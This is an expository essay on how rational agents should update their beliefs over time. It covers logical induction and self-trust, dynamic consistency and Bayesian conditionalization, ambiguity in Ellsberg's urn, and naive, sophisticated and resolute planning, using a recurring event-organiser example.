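This guarantee holds only from the agent's own point of view. Suppose she is certain that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time and gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, but the coin is fair. Whenever heads and tails are level, her probability for each hypothesis returns to 0.5, and the next toss moves it to 1/3 or 2/3. With a fair coin this will happen infinitely often, so her beliefs never settle, even though she conditionalizes on every toss. She is still coherent, because she gives such a sequence of tosses a probability of zero.

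### Uncertainty that a calculation would remove

Suppose the forecast is the output of a published formula, applied to readings the organiser already has. She will do the arithmetic tomorrow, and today she gives "wet" and "dry" 0.5 each. Tomorrow she will be certain of one of them, although she will have observed nothing new about the weather. Her probabilities are the same as in the original forecast example, and the average of her possible later probabilities still equals today's. But here the rules of probability forbid her from giving each forecast 0.5, because the readings already determine which one the formula will give.

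The trouble comes from the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement. An agent must therefore be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit. If the claim is false, the agent must be just as sure that it is false. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

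A logically omniscient agent can't learn anything from a calculation. The standard model therefore can't represent today's uncertainty about the result, or how that uncertainty should relate to tomorrow's beliefs. The same is true of the organiser, since no possibility has the same readings and formula but a different answer. Treating her computer as a measuring instrument doesn't help if she knows which program it runs and that it works properly, because its output then follows from what she already knows.

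Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed weaker standards of coherence for agents who haven't worked everything out. One such standard applies the rule about implication only after the agent has proved that A implies B. This permits uncertainty about the digit of π, but it doesn't determine the probability before the proof, when 0.1 looks much more sensible than 0.9. Ordinary sure-loss arguments can't settle the choice, because they count any uncertainty of this sort as irrational. As Ellery Eells noted, a bookmaker who has done a calculation that you haven't can take your money for certain.

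### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard that a limited agent can meet. Each day the agent sets prices for sentences in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every sentence with a proof of at most n characters.

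Traders buy and sell shares at the agent's prices. A trader is a strategy that specifies how many shares to buy or sell on each day at each possible set of prices. A computer must be able to work out the strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The amounts traded must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price can't switch the trader from heavy buying to heavy selling.

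A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The possible gains and losses come from valuing the trader's shares in every way consistent with the theorems proved so far. For example, suppose the agent keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the sentence is proved, then gains 50 cents a day. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

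An agent fails this standard only if it keeps making a kind of mistake that an efficient strategy could profit from. Merely not knowing something isn't enough. A trader who knows a difficult theorem can profit until the agent corrects its price, but this counts as exploitation only if the profits grow without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist and gave a program for one. The program simulates more and more traders, holds each to a budget and combines them into one. On day n, it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. The continuity condition ensures that such prices exist. The gains over all days add up to at most $1, so the combined trader can't exploit the agent.

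Every logical inductor's prices do converge, whereas the coin observer merely expects convergence. In the limit, the prices obey the ordinary rules of probability. The agent learns patterns well before then. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take vastly longer to run on each successive input. The agent learns to be nearly certain by day n that the output for input n will be one of these three, long before it could finish running the program on that input. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the agent learns to assign a probability of about 0.1 to such a digit being a 7.

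The choice of traders partly settles in advance what the agent can be expected to know. Garrabrant and colleagues say they could have used a stricter or looser limit on computing time, which would give weaker or stronger agents. The market is still useful, because they designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, and ten further properties that writers had wanted from such an agent all followed from that one criterion.

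### What the self-trust theorem guarantees

The theorems about later beliefs concern a sequence of sentences, one for each day, that an efficient program can write out. They also use a rule that pairs each day n with some later day. Let φ be the sentence for day n, and let P_now and P_later be the agent's probabilities on the two days. The counterpart of the expectation form of Reflection is

P_now(φ) ≈ the agent's expectation, now, of P_later(φ),

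where ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows.

The self-trust theorem is closer to the conditional form. Roughly, it says that P_now(φ given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least p. An agent that now thinks a conjecture unlikely would still give it at least about 0.95 on the supposition that it will later be more than 95% confident of it. The exact statement is

E_now(T × S) ≳ p × E_now(S).

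Here E_now is the agent's present expectation, and T is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. S is a gradual test of whether P_later(φ) exceeds p. It is 0 if P_later(φ) is p or less, 1 if P_later(φ) is above p by more than a small margin, and rises steadily in between. The sign ≳ means that for any error, however small, there is a day after which the left side never falls short of the right by more than that error. If S could only be 0 or 1, dividing both sides by the probability that S is 1 would give the rough version.

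In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short account of the same work, Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". The theorem guarantees this trust only in the long run, not for a single sentence on a particular day. An agent could set absurd prices for its first million days and still be a logical inductor if it behaved well afterwards, since finitely many bad days can't give a trader unlimited profits. A logical inductor may therefore violate Reflection badly on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how fast the errors shrink are poor, and call their algorithm impractical.

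The guarantee is also weak for later beliefs that the agent thinks unlikely. Suppose it gives a probability of about 0.001 to becoming more than 95% confident of φ, and the error on that day is 0.001. The right side is then about 0.00095, which is less than the error, so the agent may give φ any probability conditional on becoming that confident. For a sequence of ever less likely beliefs, this can remain true however long the agent runs.

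The test has to be gradual because some sentences are about the agent's own later beliefs. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so on that supposition the agent should give φ a probability of 0, but the conditional form of Reflection would require at least 0.5. A logical inductor learns to give the correct probability here, and to give roughly 0.5 if the supposition is only that its later probability will be extremely close to 0.5. It can therefore trust itself approximately, whereas Löb's theorem severely limits how far a formal proof system can trust its own proofs.

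### Which later beliefs the agent should trust

None of this means that an agent should trust every belief it will later hold, such as one caused by the drug LSQ. A natural view is that a later belief deserves trust when it continues reasoning that the agent now endorses. The self-trust theorem fits this view because P_later is defined by a mathematical procedure, which the agent reasons about as it would any other long calculation. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the computer running the procedure, the theorem gives no reason to believe the output.

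However, radical probabilism doesn't by itself support this view. Skyrms' conditions require agreement between present and later probabilities, but they don't limit which processes an agent may endorse. Someone who regarded LSQ as an excellent way to reach conclusions could be coherent. Logical induction supplies a definite process, but meeting its criterion isn't enough to give another agent reason to trust the result. Two logical inductors can settle on different probabilities for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and neither then has reason to defer to the other, even if one has thought for much longer.

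It is also hard to say which outside influences corrupt reasoning. A logical inductor gets its list of theorems from outside and is designed to treat them as true. People are influenced by books, conversations and drugs, and have to decide which of these are part of thinking and which interfere with it.

Finally, a logical inductor can have accurate beliefs about the program it is running without knowing that it is running that program. To use the theorem to predict what it will believe tomorrow, it must also assume that its machine will run the program correctly. The organiser faces a similar problem when she plans to work out the forecaster's formula. Whether she should trust tomorrow's answer depends on how often she makes arithmetic mistakes, which she can learn only from experience.

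## Dynamic consistency of preferences and what it implies for updating

If the organiser doubts that she will do the arithmetic correctly tomorrow, she will want to decide today rather than leave the decision to her later self. Economists often start from preferences like this instead of from probabilities. They ask how an agent's preferences today should relate to its preferences after it learns something, and then work out what the answer implies for its beliefs.

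### Preferences before and after the evidence

These preferences are between acts. An act, in the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 sense, is an option described by its result in each possible state of the world. Each of the organiser's four plans is an act. For example, "Outdoors only after 'dry'" gives her 3 if the announcement is "wet", 10 if it is "dry" and no rain falls, and −10 if it is "dry" and it rains.

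Take two acts, f and g, that give the same result in every state where E is false. Dynamic consistency requires that

the agent prefers f to g today if and only if it will prefer f to g on learning E.

The plans "outdoors only after 'dry'" and "indoors whatever the forecast" differ only if the forecast is "dry". Today the calm organiser and the worried organiser both value the first plan at 4.5 and the second at 3. After a "dry" forecast, the calm organiser values outdoors at 6 and indoors at 3, so her preference stays the same. The worried organiser will then give rain a probability of 0.5, which makes outdoors worth 0, so her preference will reverse.

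The restriction to acts that agree where E is false is essential. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, describe someone who divides a budget among bets on several events. Once she learns that E is true, she would rather have put everything on E. Her preferences are still consistent, because putting everything on E would have left her with nothing if E had been false.

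Hanany and Klibanoff mention two common reasons for wanting dynamic consistency. Without it, an agent may make a series of choices that leaves it worse off whatever happens, and it may be better off without free information. The worried organiser comes close to the second problem, since the forecast is worth 1.5 to the calm organiser and nothing to her.

### Consequentialism and the sure-thing principle

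Consequentialism, which in this field is unrelated to the moral theory, requires that once the agent knows E, its preferences depend only on what the acts give in states where E is true. After "dry", the organiser should ignore what she would have done after "wet" and which plan she made yesterday. The worried organiser satisfies this requirement because she considers only what can still happen, even though she judges it by probabilities that she rejects today.

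Savage's sure-thing principle is different again, because its formal version constrains an agent's preferences at a single time. In his example, a businessman is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy without knowing. This reasoning assumes that his purchase won't affect the election. In his formal theory, Savage avoided mentioning what the agent knows. He required that if acts f and g give the same result wherever E is false, the preference between them must not depend on what that result is.

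Dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply the formal principle. Suppose f and g both give 3 if E is false, and the agent prefers f to g today. Dynamic consistency implies that it will still prefer f on learning E. If the 3 is changed to a 7 in both acts, consequentialism implies that the agent will still prefer f on learning E, because the change affects only states it will have ruled out. Dynamic consistency then requires the agent to prefer the new f to the new g today.

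The argument also assumes reduction, which means the agent cares only about a plan's result in each state, not about the order in which it learns things.

### From consistency to conditionalization

Suppose an agent maximises expected utility with the same utilities before and after it learns E, satisfies consequentialism, and gives E a probability above zero today. Then it is dynamically consistent about E if and only if it conditionalizes on E. Economists long took this for granted, and Ghirardato (2002) formally proved it in Savage's setting in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, assumed less. They replaced the sure-thing principle in Savage's axioms with a strong form of dynamic consistency and found that the agent must still act on a single probability for each event and update it by Bayes' rule.

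We can show why with just two tickets if we measure utility in dollars. One pays the organiser $1 if the announcement is "wet" and it rains. The other pays c dollars if the announcement is "wet", whether or not it rains.

1. Today the first ticket is worth 0.3 to her and the second 0.5 × c, so she is indifferent between them if c is 0.6.
2. Both pay nothing after "dry", so dynamic consistency applies, and she must still be indifferent after "wet".
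3. After "wet", consequentialism lets her ignore the "dry" possibilities. The ticket on rain is then worth her new probability for rain, and the other is worth 0.6.
4. Her new probability for rain must therefore be 0.6, which is what conditionalization requires.

The same steps give c = P(A and E) / P(E) for any A and E. Conversely, if f and g differ only where E is true, the difference between their expected utilities today is P(E) times the difference between their expected utilities given E. Since P(E) is positive, the two differences have the same sign.

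The result doesn't require the full definition of dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the plan the agent chose remain the best available. They prove that conditionalization is still the only update rule that meets this requirement for an expected utility maximiser, provided that the rule doesn't depend on which options the agent has.

This argument has an advantage over the sure-loss arguments because it involves no bookmaker. Like them, though, it doesn't show whether today's preferences or tomorrow's are at fault. It also depends on the assumption that utilities stay constant. If the organiser conditionalizes perfectly but comes to dislike the hall overnight, her preferences will be inconsistent over time even though her beliefs are not at fault.

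### Information the agent does not fully trust

The probabilities in the theorem are the agent's own, including those for what a source will report, so an observer with different probabilities may wrongly conclude that the agent is updating badly. Suppose the forecaster's published record is that he announces "wet" with probability 0.75 if rain is coming and one third if it is not. An organiser whose probability of rain is 0.4 would move to 0.6 on hearing "wet" if she trusted this record. But suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the record is worthless and that he announces "wet" half the time regardless. She then gives "wet" a probability of 0.625 if rain is coming and about 0.417 if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, her probability of rain should rise to exactly 0.5, so she is dynamically consistent if she moves only that far.

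Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, generalize this point. Any agent who satisfies dynamic consistency acts like a Bayesian with some view of how its information arises. We can identify that view uniquely from the agent's preferences if we observe its choices among bets on both the world and the reports. When only bets on the world are available, Noor and Yang look for another sign of distrust. An agent who fully trusts a stated record should respond only to a report's relative likelihoods across states, so making the report a thousand times rarer in every state shouldn't change how the agent updates on it.

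In their example, someone gets a text message from a sibling's number asking for money. If the sibling texts often, she sends the money. If the sibling hardly ever texts, the message is rarer both when the sibling needs money and when the sibling doesn't, by the same factor. Yet she may now refuse, because a scammer has become the likelier explanation. Noor and Yang prove that if an agent violates only this condition, and keeps the other properties they use to characterise Bayesian updating, its beliefs after a report s follow Bayes' rule with the likelihoods

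t × (stated likelihood of s) + (1 − t) × (likelihood of s under the agent's alternative theory),

where t is its trust in the stated record. The agent also revises its trust, which rises if the stated record made the report more likely than the alternative did and falls if it made the report less likely.

One of their conditions adapts the sure-thing principle. If the agent would prefer f to g after a report whichever of two sources it came from, it should also prefer f when it doesn't know which source produced the report. They point out that this is not dynamic consistency in the sense above, since it compares only preferences held after the report. But the condition does require the agent to fix its trust and its alternative theory for every record the source might state. An agent that chooses them afresh for each record can pay to swap f for g and then swap back for free.

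### Ellsberg's urn

The theorem assumes that the agent has a single probability for each event. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that seem reasonable to many people but fit no single probability. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $1 on a randomly drawn ball being red than on it being black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", again choosing the bet whose chance of winning they know.

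These preferences violate the sure-thing principle. The second pair of tickets is the first pair with "or yellow" added to each ticket, and this shared addition reverses the preference.

Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and often represent it by a set of probability distributions. Here red has probability 1/3 in every distribution, and black has anything from 0 to 2/3. In a model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a cautious agent values each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. Suppose such an agent learns that the ball is not yellow and conditionalizes each distribution separately, which economists call prior-by-prior updating. If the urn has b black balls, the probability of red is then 30/(30 + b), which ranges from 1/3 when b = 60 to 1 when b = 0.

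| The ticket pays $1 if the ball is | Lowest probability beforehand | Lowest probability after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

Beforehand, the agent prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", by 2/3 to 1/3. After learning "not yellow", it prefers red to black, by 1/3 to 0. The two original bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so this reversal violates dynamic consistency. It occurs without any miscalculation because black and yellow balls together number 60. Uncertainty about how many are black therefore cancels out in a bet on both colors, but not once yellow is ruled out.

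The reversal makes information harmful. If the agent will hear whether the ball is yellow before it chooses, it will end up with "red or yellow", which it values today at 1/3. If it chooses first, it gets a bet it values at 2/3. It would pay up to 33 cents to avoid being told.

Ellsberg's preferences violate the sure-thing principle, which follows from dynamic consistency, consequentialism and reduction together. Anyone who has these preferences must therefore give up one of the three, however they update the set. *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis, 2019) describes the choice as one between consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) instead give up reduction. Their agents reason backwards from the end of the decision tree and consider only what can still happen, but they may care about when they learn things.

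The conflict comes from judging by the worst case, not merely from having a set of probabilities. An agent could instead prefer f to g only if f is better under every probability in the set, and otherwise have no preference. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) notes that for preferences like these, which the economist Truman Bewley studied, dynamic consistency is equivalent to prior-by-prior updating. In the urn example, such an agent has no preference between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" beforehand, and none between black and red afterwards. Its preferences are consistent, but they don't determine which ticket to pick when it has to choose one.

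### Restricting the set of probabilities

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) keep both dynamic consistency and consequentialism by limiting which sets of priors a cautious agent may use. They prove that such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates prior by prior and its set is "rectangular". If a set is rectangular, combining one prior's probability of "yellow" with another's probabilities given "not yellow" gives a prior that is also in the set.

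The original set for the urn fails this test. One member gives yellow probability 0, and another gives black probability 0 once yellow is ruled out, but no member does both. Adding all the missing combinations lowers the value of "black or yellow" from 2/3 to 0 and leaves "red or yellow" at 1/3. The agent is now consistent because it prefers "red or yellow" from the start, rather than switching to it once yellow is ruled out.

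The larger set is also an odd description of the urn, because it includes probabilities for red from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider reply that we shouldn't read the set as a list of what the agent thinks possible, because it also reflects the agent's reasoning about its later choices. They concede that dynamic consistency is "problematic" in the urn, and recommend their model for other settings. In one of these, a quantity goes up or down by one each day, and the agent knows only that the probability of a rise lies within some interval, whatever happened before. The agent's uncertainty concerns one step at a time, so a rectangular set describes it naturally.

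Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what kind of information the agent will get. The original set is rectangular if the agent will hear whether the ball is red, since the probability of red is fixed and the rest can be split between black and yellow in any way. An agent that doesn't know what kind of information it will get therefore can't tell whether it will still want to follow its plans.

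### Letting the plan affect the update

Hanany and Klibanoff keep Ellsberg's preferences and dynamic consistency, and give up consequentialism. Their agent conditionalizes only some of the probability distributions in its set, and which ones depends on its plan. Suppose it planned to bet on "black or yellow" and learns "not yellow". It drops every distribution on which red is more likely than black. Black then has a probability of at least 1/2 and red may have as little as 1/3, so the agent stays with black. If it had planned to bet on red alone, it would drop the distributions on which black is more likely, and stay with red.

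An agent could satisfy both plans by giving red and black a probability of 1/2 each after learning "not yellow", but this fails if each pair also includes a ticket that pays 60 cents if the ball is red or black and, in the second pair, $1 if it is yellow. The new ticket doesn't change the agent's best choices beforehand. But after "not yellow", the agent must give black at least 0.6 to stick with black, and red at least 0.6 to stick with red. No single set of later probabilities does both. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a cautious agent's update must in general depend on the options it had, as well as on its evidence and its chosen plan.

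The chosen plan stays optimal under their approach, and the update can also preserve ties between it and available plans that differ from it only if E is true. But they prove that no rule of this type can always preserve the agent's ranking of the plans it rejected. The follow-up *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other models of ambiguity. Hill (2020) instead argues that economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version removes the conflict.

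Plan-dependent updating makes it harder for an agent to predict its own beliefs, because the same information can lead to different beliefs depending on the agent's plan and the alternatives it had. To predict its beliefs after learning something, the agent also has to know what it will have planned and which alternatives it will have had.

### Is the inconsistency a reason to reject Ellsberg's choices?

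Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept that an agent either responds to irrelevant sunk costs or avoids information, both of which most economists think absurd. In Ellsberg's urn, an agent with plan-dependent updating bets on black if it holds an extra ticket on yellow and on red if it doesn't, even though it knows in both cases that the ball isn't yellow and the extra ticket is worthless. An agent without plan-dependent updating pays not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

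Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it, so people learn to avoid such bets. They then misapply the habit in a laboratory. An agent with no reason to think black likelier than yellow could give each colour a probability of 1/3. It would then satisfy every principle above and be indifferent between the tickets in each pair.

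Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the seemingly absurd behaviour results from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. This seems right about avoiding information. If an agent foresees that being told about yellow will lead it to a choice it now thinks worse, refusing to be told is sensible, just as it was sensible for Ulysses to restrict what he could do after hearing the sirens. The reply is less convincing as a defence of the whole pattern. Ulysses blamed the song for his later preference, but the cautious agent endorses the way it will update, so it has nothing comparable to blame for a result it still wants to avoid.

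If rationality requires indifference between a bet that wins on 30 balls and one that wins on somewhere between 0 and 60, the theorem applies and the agent should conditionalize. Otherwise, the agent has to give up one of the principles, and the urn example alone doesn't show which.

### Rules chosen before the data arrive

Statisticians face the same conflict when they choose a rule for its worst-case performance. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) mentions a regulator that publishes a rule for approving drugs and then rejects a drug whose trial data satisfy it. To call this inconsistent, we need to know what the regulator should prefer once it has the data, and worst-case rules often don't specify this. One way to specify it is to start from every possible probability and update each one, but this can prevent an agent from learning anything. If the organiser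 begins with every probability for rain between 0 and 1, she still has every probability between 0 and 1 after "wet".

Lim and Park show that, under standard conditions, a worst-case rule is Bayes-optimal for a "least favourable" prior, and that what the rule recommends after the data is optimal under that prior's update. But the prior depends on the problem and on the available rules, so it need not match the statistician's beliefs. They suggest that the rule is credible only if it would be reasonable to act on the updated prior after seeing the data. They also propose rules that are consistent by design. The statistician needs probabilities only for what the data will show, may use any method to choose an act once the data are in, and evaluates the whole procedure by working backwards.

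Another departure occurs when an analyst re-estimates the set of probabilities as data arrive. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) gives an example in which a hypothesis H has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and a signal that is four times as likely if H is true raises this range to about 0.63 to 0.90. A risky act pays 1 if H is true and −1 if it is false, and a safe act pays 0.3. Under the updated range, the risky act is worth about 0.26 in the worst case, so a cautious agent plans to choose the safe act after the signal. If the agent instead builds a new range around its latest estimate, from 0.7 to 0.9, the risky act is worth 0.4 in the worst case and the agent takes it.

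Analysts rebuild such ranges because they want them to narrow as evidence accumulates. Prior-by-prior updating doesn't narrow them when width is measured by the ratio of the highest odds to the lowest. In the example, the odds on H at the top of the range are 49/9 times the odds at the bottom, both before and after the signal, because the signal multiplies both by four. Yanç proves that if evidence can point in any direction and be arbitrarily weak, no continuous method of rebuilding can both always match the updated set and shrink the range to a single intermediate probability, unless there was no ambiguity to begin with.

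Some statistical methods resemble conditionalization but don't produce beliefs. They multiply the weight of each candidate parameter by exp(−k × loss), where the loss measures how badly the parameter fits the data and k is a constant the analyst chooses. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, show that this is conditionalization only if the loss is the negative logarithm of the data's probability given the parameter, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise, they interpret the weights as a randomised rule for choosing among the parameters. Even then, processing the data in two batches gives the same weights as processing them together, so this kind of consistency over time isn't enough to make the weights conditional beliefs.

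### Events the agent had ruled out

The theorem also assumes that E has a positive probability. Suppose the organiser is certain that the forecaster will announce "wet" or "dry", but he announces "snow". She had considered snow but given it probability 0. The formula for conditional probability then divides by zero, and dynamic consistency doesn't determine her new beliefs either. Two plans that differ only after "snow" have the same expected utility today, so she is indifferent between them. If dynamic consistency applied here, she would also have to be indifferent between all her options after "snow". Economists therefore restrict the definition of dynamic consistency to events with positive probability, which leaves her free to believe anything compatible with the announcement.

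In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) propose that an agent adopt the belief closest to its old one among those compatible with what it has learned. Each agent has its own measure of closeness, and many measures yield conditionalization whenever E has positive probability. Minimizing ordinary geometric distance instead divides the probability of the eliminated possibilities equally among the remaining ones, so after learning "wet" the calm organiser would give rain 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 instead of 0.6. With other measures, the agent conditionalizes when it can and switches to a second, reserve set of probabilities when it learns something it had ruled out.

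Apart from expected utility and consequentialism, the proposal requires only a weak kind of coherence. Suppose the organiser would become certain of snow on hearing "snow or sleet", and also on hearing "snow or hail". She must then have the same beliefs in both cases, for example about how heavy the snow will be.

In Pietro Ortoleva's 2012 hypothesis-testing model, the agent has a prior and also some opinion about other priors it might have held. If its prior made the news likely enough, the agent conditionalizes. Otherwise, it abandons the prior and picks the alternative that best explains what happened. Dominiak and colleagues prove that this model, though it looks quite different from the previous one, allows exactly the same behaviour.

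Roger Myerson's conditional probability systems are more demanding. Game theorists use them to describe what a player would believe after a move that she was certain nobody would make. The agent has probabilities conditional on every event in advance, including events with probability 0, and these must be consistent with one another. Suppose that after "snow" the organiser would give heavy snow 0.2, light snow 0.5 and sleet 0.3. If she then learns that there will be no sleet, she must give heavy snow 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Her beliefs right after the surprise are unconstrained, but after that she has to conditionalize again.

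Ortoleva's agent may abandon its prior even after news it considered improbable but not impossible, which violates dynamic consistency. In Noor and Yang's example, a person who suspects a scam also changes her mind sharply after an improbable message, but she remains dynamically consistent because she gave the scam some probability before the message came and so could have planned for it.

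## Planning when one's later beliefs will differ

The worried organiser knows today that she will not carry out her best plan, which is worth 4.5. After "dry" she will move everyone indoors, so she will get only 3. She has to decide today what to do about tomorrow's choice, which she expects to get wrong.

### Three kinds of planner

In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz studied consumers who make a spending plan and then abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. A naive planner picks the plan that looks best today and assumes she will follow it. A sophisticated planner first works out what she will choose at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on back to the present. She then picks the best plan that she would actually follow. The philosopher Edward McClennen later added the resolute planner, who adopts the plan that looks best today and carries it out even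 if she later prefers something else.

| Planner | Value she expects today | Choice after "dry" | Actual value, by today's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4.5 | Indoors | 3 |
| Sophisticated | 3 | Indoors | 3 |
| Resolute | 4.5 | Outdoors | 4.5 |

The naive organiser loses nothing here because the forecast is free. If the forecaster charged 1, she would pay, since she thinks the forecast is worth 1.5 to her, and would end up with 2. The sophisticated organiser would not buy the forecast and would book the hall, which is worth 3.

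Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews a starker case from the economist Peter Hammond. Someone would most like to try a drug and then stop, would next prefer never to try it, and would least like to become an addict. Once he has tried it, he will prefer to keep taking it. He becomes an addict if he is naive, never starts if he is sophisticated, and tries the drug and stops if he is resolute.

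A sophisticated planner can do better if she can bind herself. The worried organiser might sign a contract today that obliges her crew to set up outdoors after "dry", whatever she tells them tomorrow. This raises the value of her position from 3 to 4.5, so she should pay up to 1.5 for it. The uncertain organiser has only a 0.2 chance of losing her calm and expects 4.2 without a contract (0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 3), so she should pay at most 0.3. Spohn points out in *Strategic Rationality* that such commitment is a special case of sophisticated planning, in which the agent moves into a situation where she can no longer make the choice she fears.

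A commitment should restrict only the choice the agent expects to get wrong. Suppose the organiser cannot arrange a contract, only a penalty for using the hall. The penalty must exceed 3 to keep her outdoors after "dry". If it applies only after "dry", she will never incur it, and it works as well as the contract. If it applies whatever the forecast, she will incur it after "wet", when she ought to be indoors. Since "wet" has a probability of 0.5, the expected loss is more than 1.5, which cancels the whole benefit of the commitment.

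### Carrying out a plan one no longer likes

The resolute organiser gets 4.5 without a contract. If the sophisticated organiser pays 1 for a contract, she holds the same event as the resolute organiser in every case but ends up 1 worse off. McClennen's main argument for resolute choice is that sophisticated planners can end up with results that are worse, whatever happens, than others they could have had.

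Lotito explains that McClennen identifies each planner by the principle she gives up. The naive planner gives up dynamic consistency, because her choices depart from her plan. The sophisticated planner gives up the principle that she should treat a plan the same whether she or a machine carries it out. The resolute planner gives up separability, which requires an agent to choose at each point as she would if the problem began there. Separability is close to what economists call consequentialism.

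Resolute choice looks most reasonable in an example where the agent's only change of belief is learning the result of a draw. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. These preferences violate expected utility theory. Suppose someone with these preferences can enter a draw that gives her a 34% chance of getting to choose between the first two options. Before the draw, she wants to take the gamble if she gets through, because that plan gives her a 33% chance of $2,500 overall rather than a 34% chance of $2,400. Once she gets through, she will prefer the certain $2,400.

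Suppose that at the start she could accept a 34% chance of $2,401 and a 66% chance of $1 instead of entering the draw. She likes this a little better than a 34% chance of $2,400, but less than a 33% chance of $2,500. If she is sophisticated, she accepts it because she knows she would not gamble after the draw. If she is resolute, she enters the draw and gambles. The economist Mark Machina proposed much the same behaviour as this resolute choice in 1989. He argued that someone who has got through the draw has also borne the risk of losing it, and that this risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant to what she should do next.

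This defence does not help the worried organiser, because she does not care about risks she has already run. After "dry", she thinks rain is more likely than her plan assumed. To follow the plan, she must hold an event she considers worth 0 when she could have one worth 3, and her only reason to do so is that she thought otherwise yesterday.

If she still believes after "dry" that she exaggerates when she is worried, she should lower her probability for rain to 0.2, and going outdoors is then the better choice. She needs resolve to follow the plan only if she remembers yesterday's warning and rejects it. In that case, it is hard to see how following the plan could be rational given what she now believes, even though she was right yesterday to hope that she would follow it.

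McClennen asks agents to stick to their plans only when they have learned nothing new. If the organiser sees a storm that her plan did not allow for, she should drop the plan. But if she is worried, she may easily mistake her worry for new information.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the same difficulty without any change of belief about the world. Someone will pay you a large reward if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make you painfully ill for several hours, but you don't have to drink it to keep the money. By morning you will have no reason to drink it, and because you know this at midnight, it seems you cannot form the intention. A resolute person forms the intention, collects the reward and drinks the toxin.

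Spohn suggests two ways to fit resolute choice into ordinary decision theory. One is to count the whole course of action as a single act, though he admits that this may look like a trick, since one has to examine the separate steps before knowing which to combine. The other is that when an agent sees that its preferences lead to a result that is bad by its own standards, this insight should change them. He expects critics to find such changes "as miraculous as is resolute choice". To make them less mysterious, he separates what a person judges best from what moves them to act, since someone can judge that drinking the toxin is best and still find it hard to drink.

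Resoluteness seems better treated as an ability some agents have than as a rule all agents should follow. If the organiser knows she keeps to her plans, sophisticated planning already leads her to choose the plan worth 4.5, because she can predict that she will carry it out. Making a resolution today can't replace the contract if she knows she doesn't keep to her plans.

Experimental results differ on how common the three types are. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007) classified most subjects as naive or resolute, with naive subjects slightly more common, and very few as sophisticated. In a later experiment, Hey and Panaccione had people divide a sum of money in two stages with a random event in between. They found that most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated and few were naive. Naive and resolute people often make the same first choice, so experimenters have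 to distinguish them by their later choices.

### What a wish for commitment reveals

An observer who can't see the organiser's beliefs can still find out what she would pay to have fewer options. *An Axiomatic Model of Non-Bayesian Updating* (Epstein, 2005) uses this to infer how someone expects to update. Its agent chooses today which menu of options she will have after each possible signal, and picks from that menu once the signal arrives. An ordinary Bayesian would never pay to have an option removed, since she can always ignore it.

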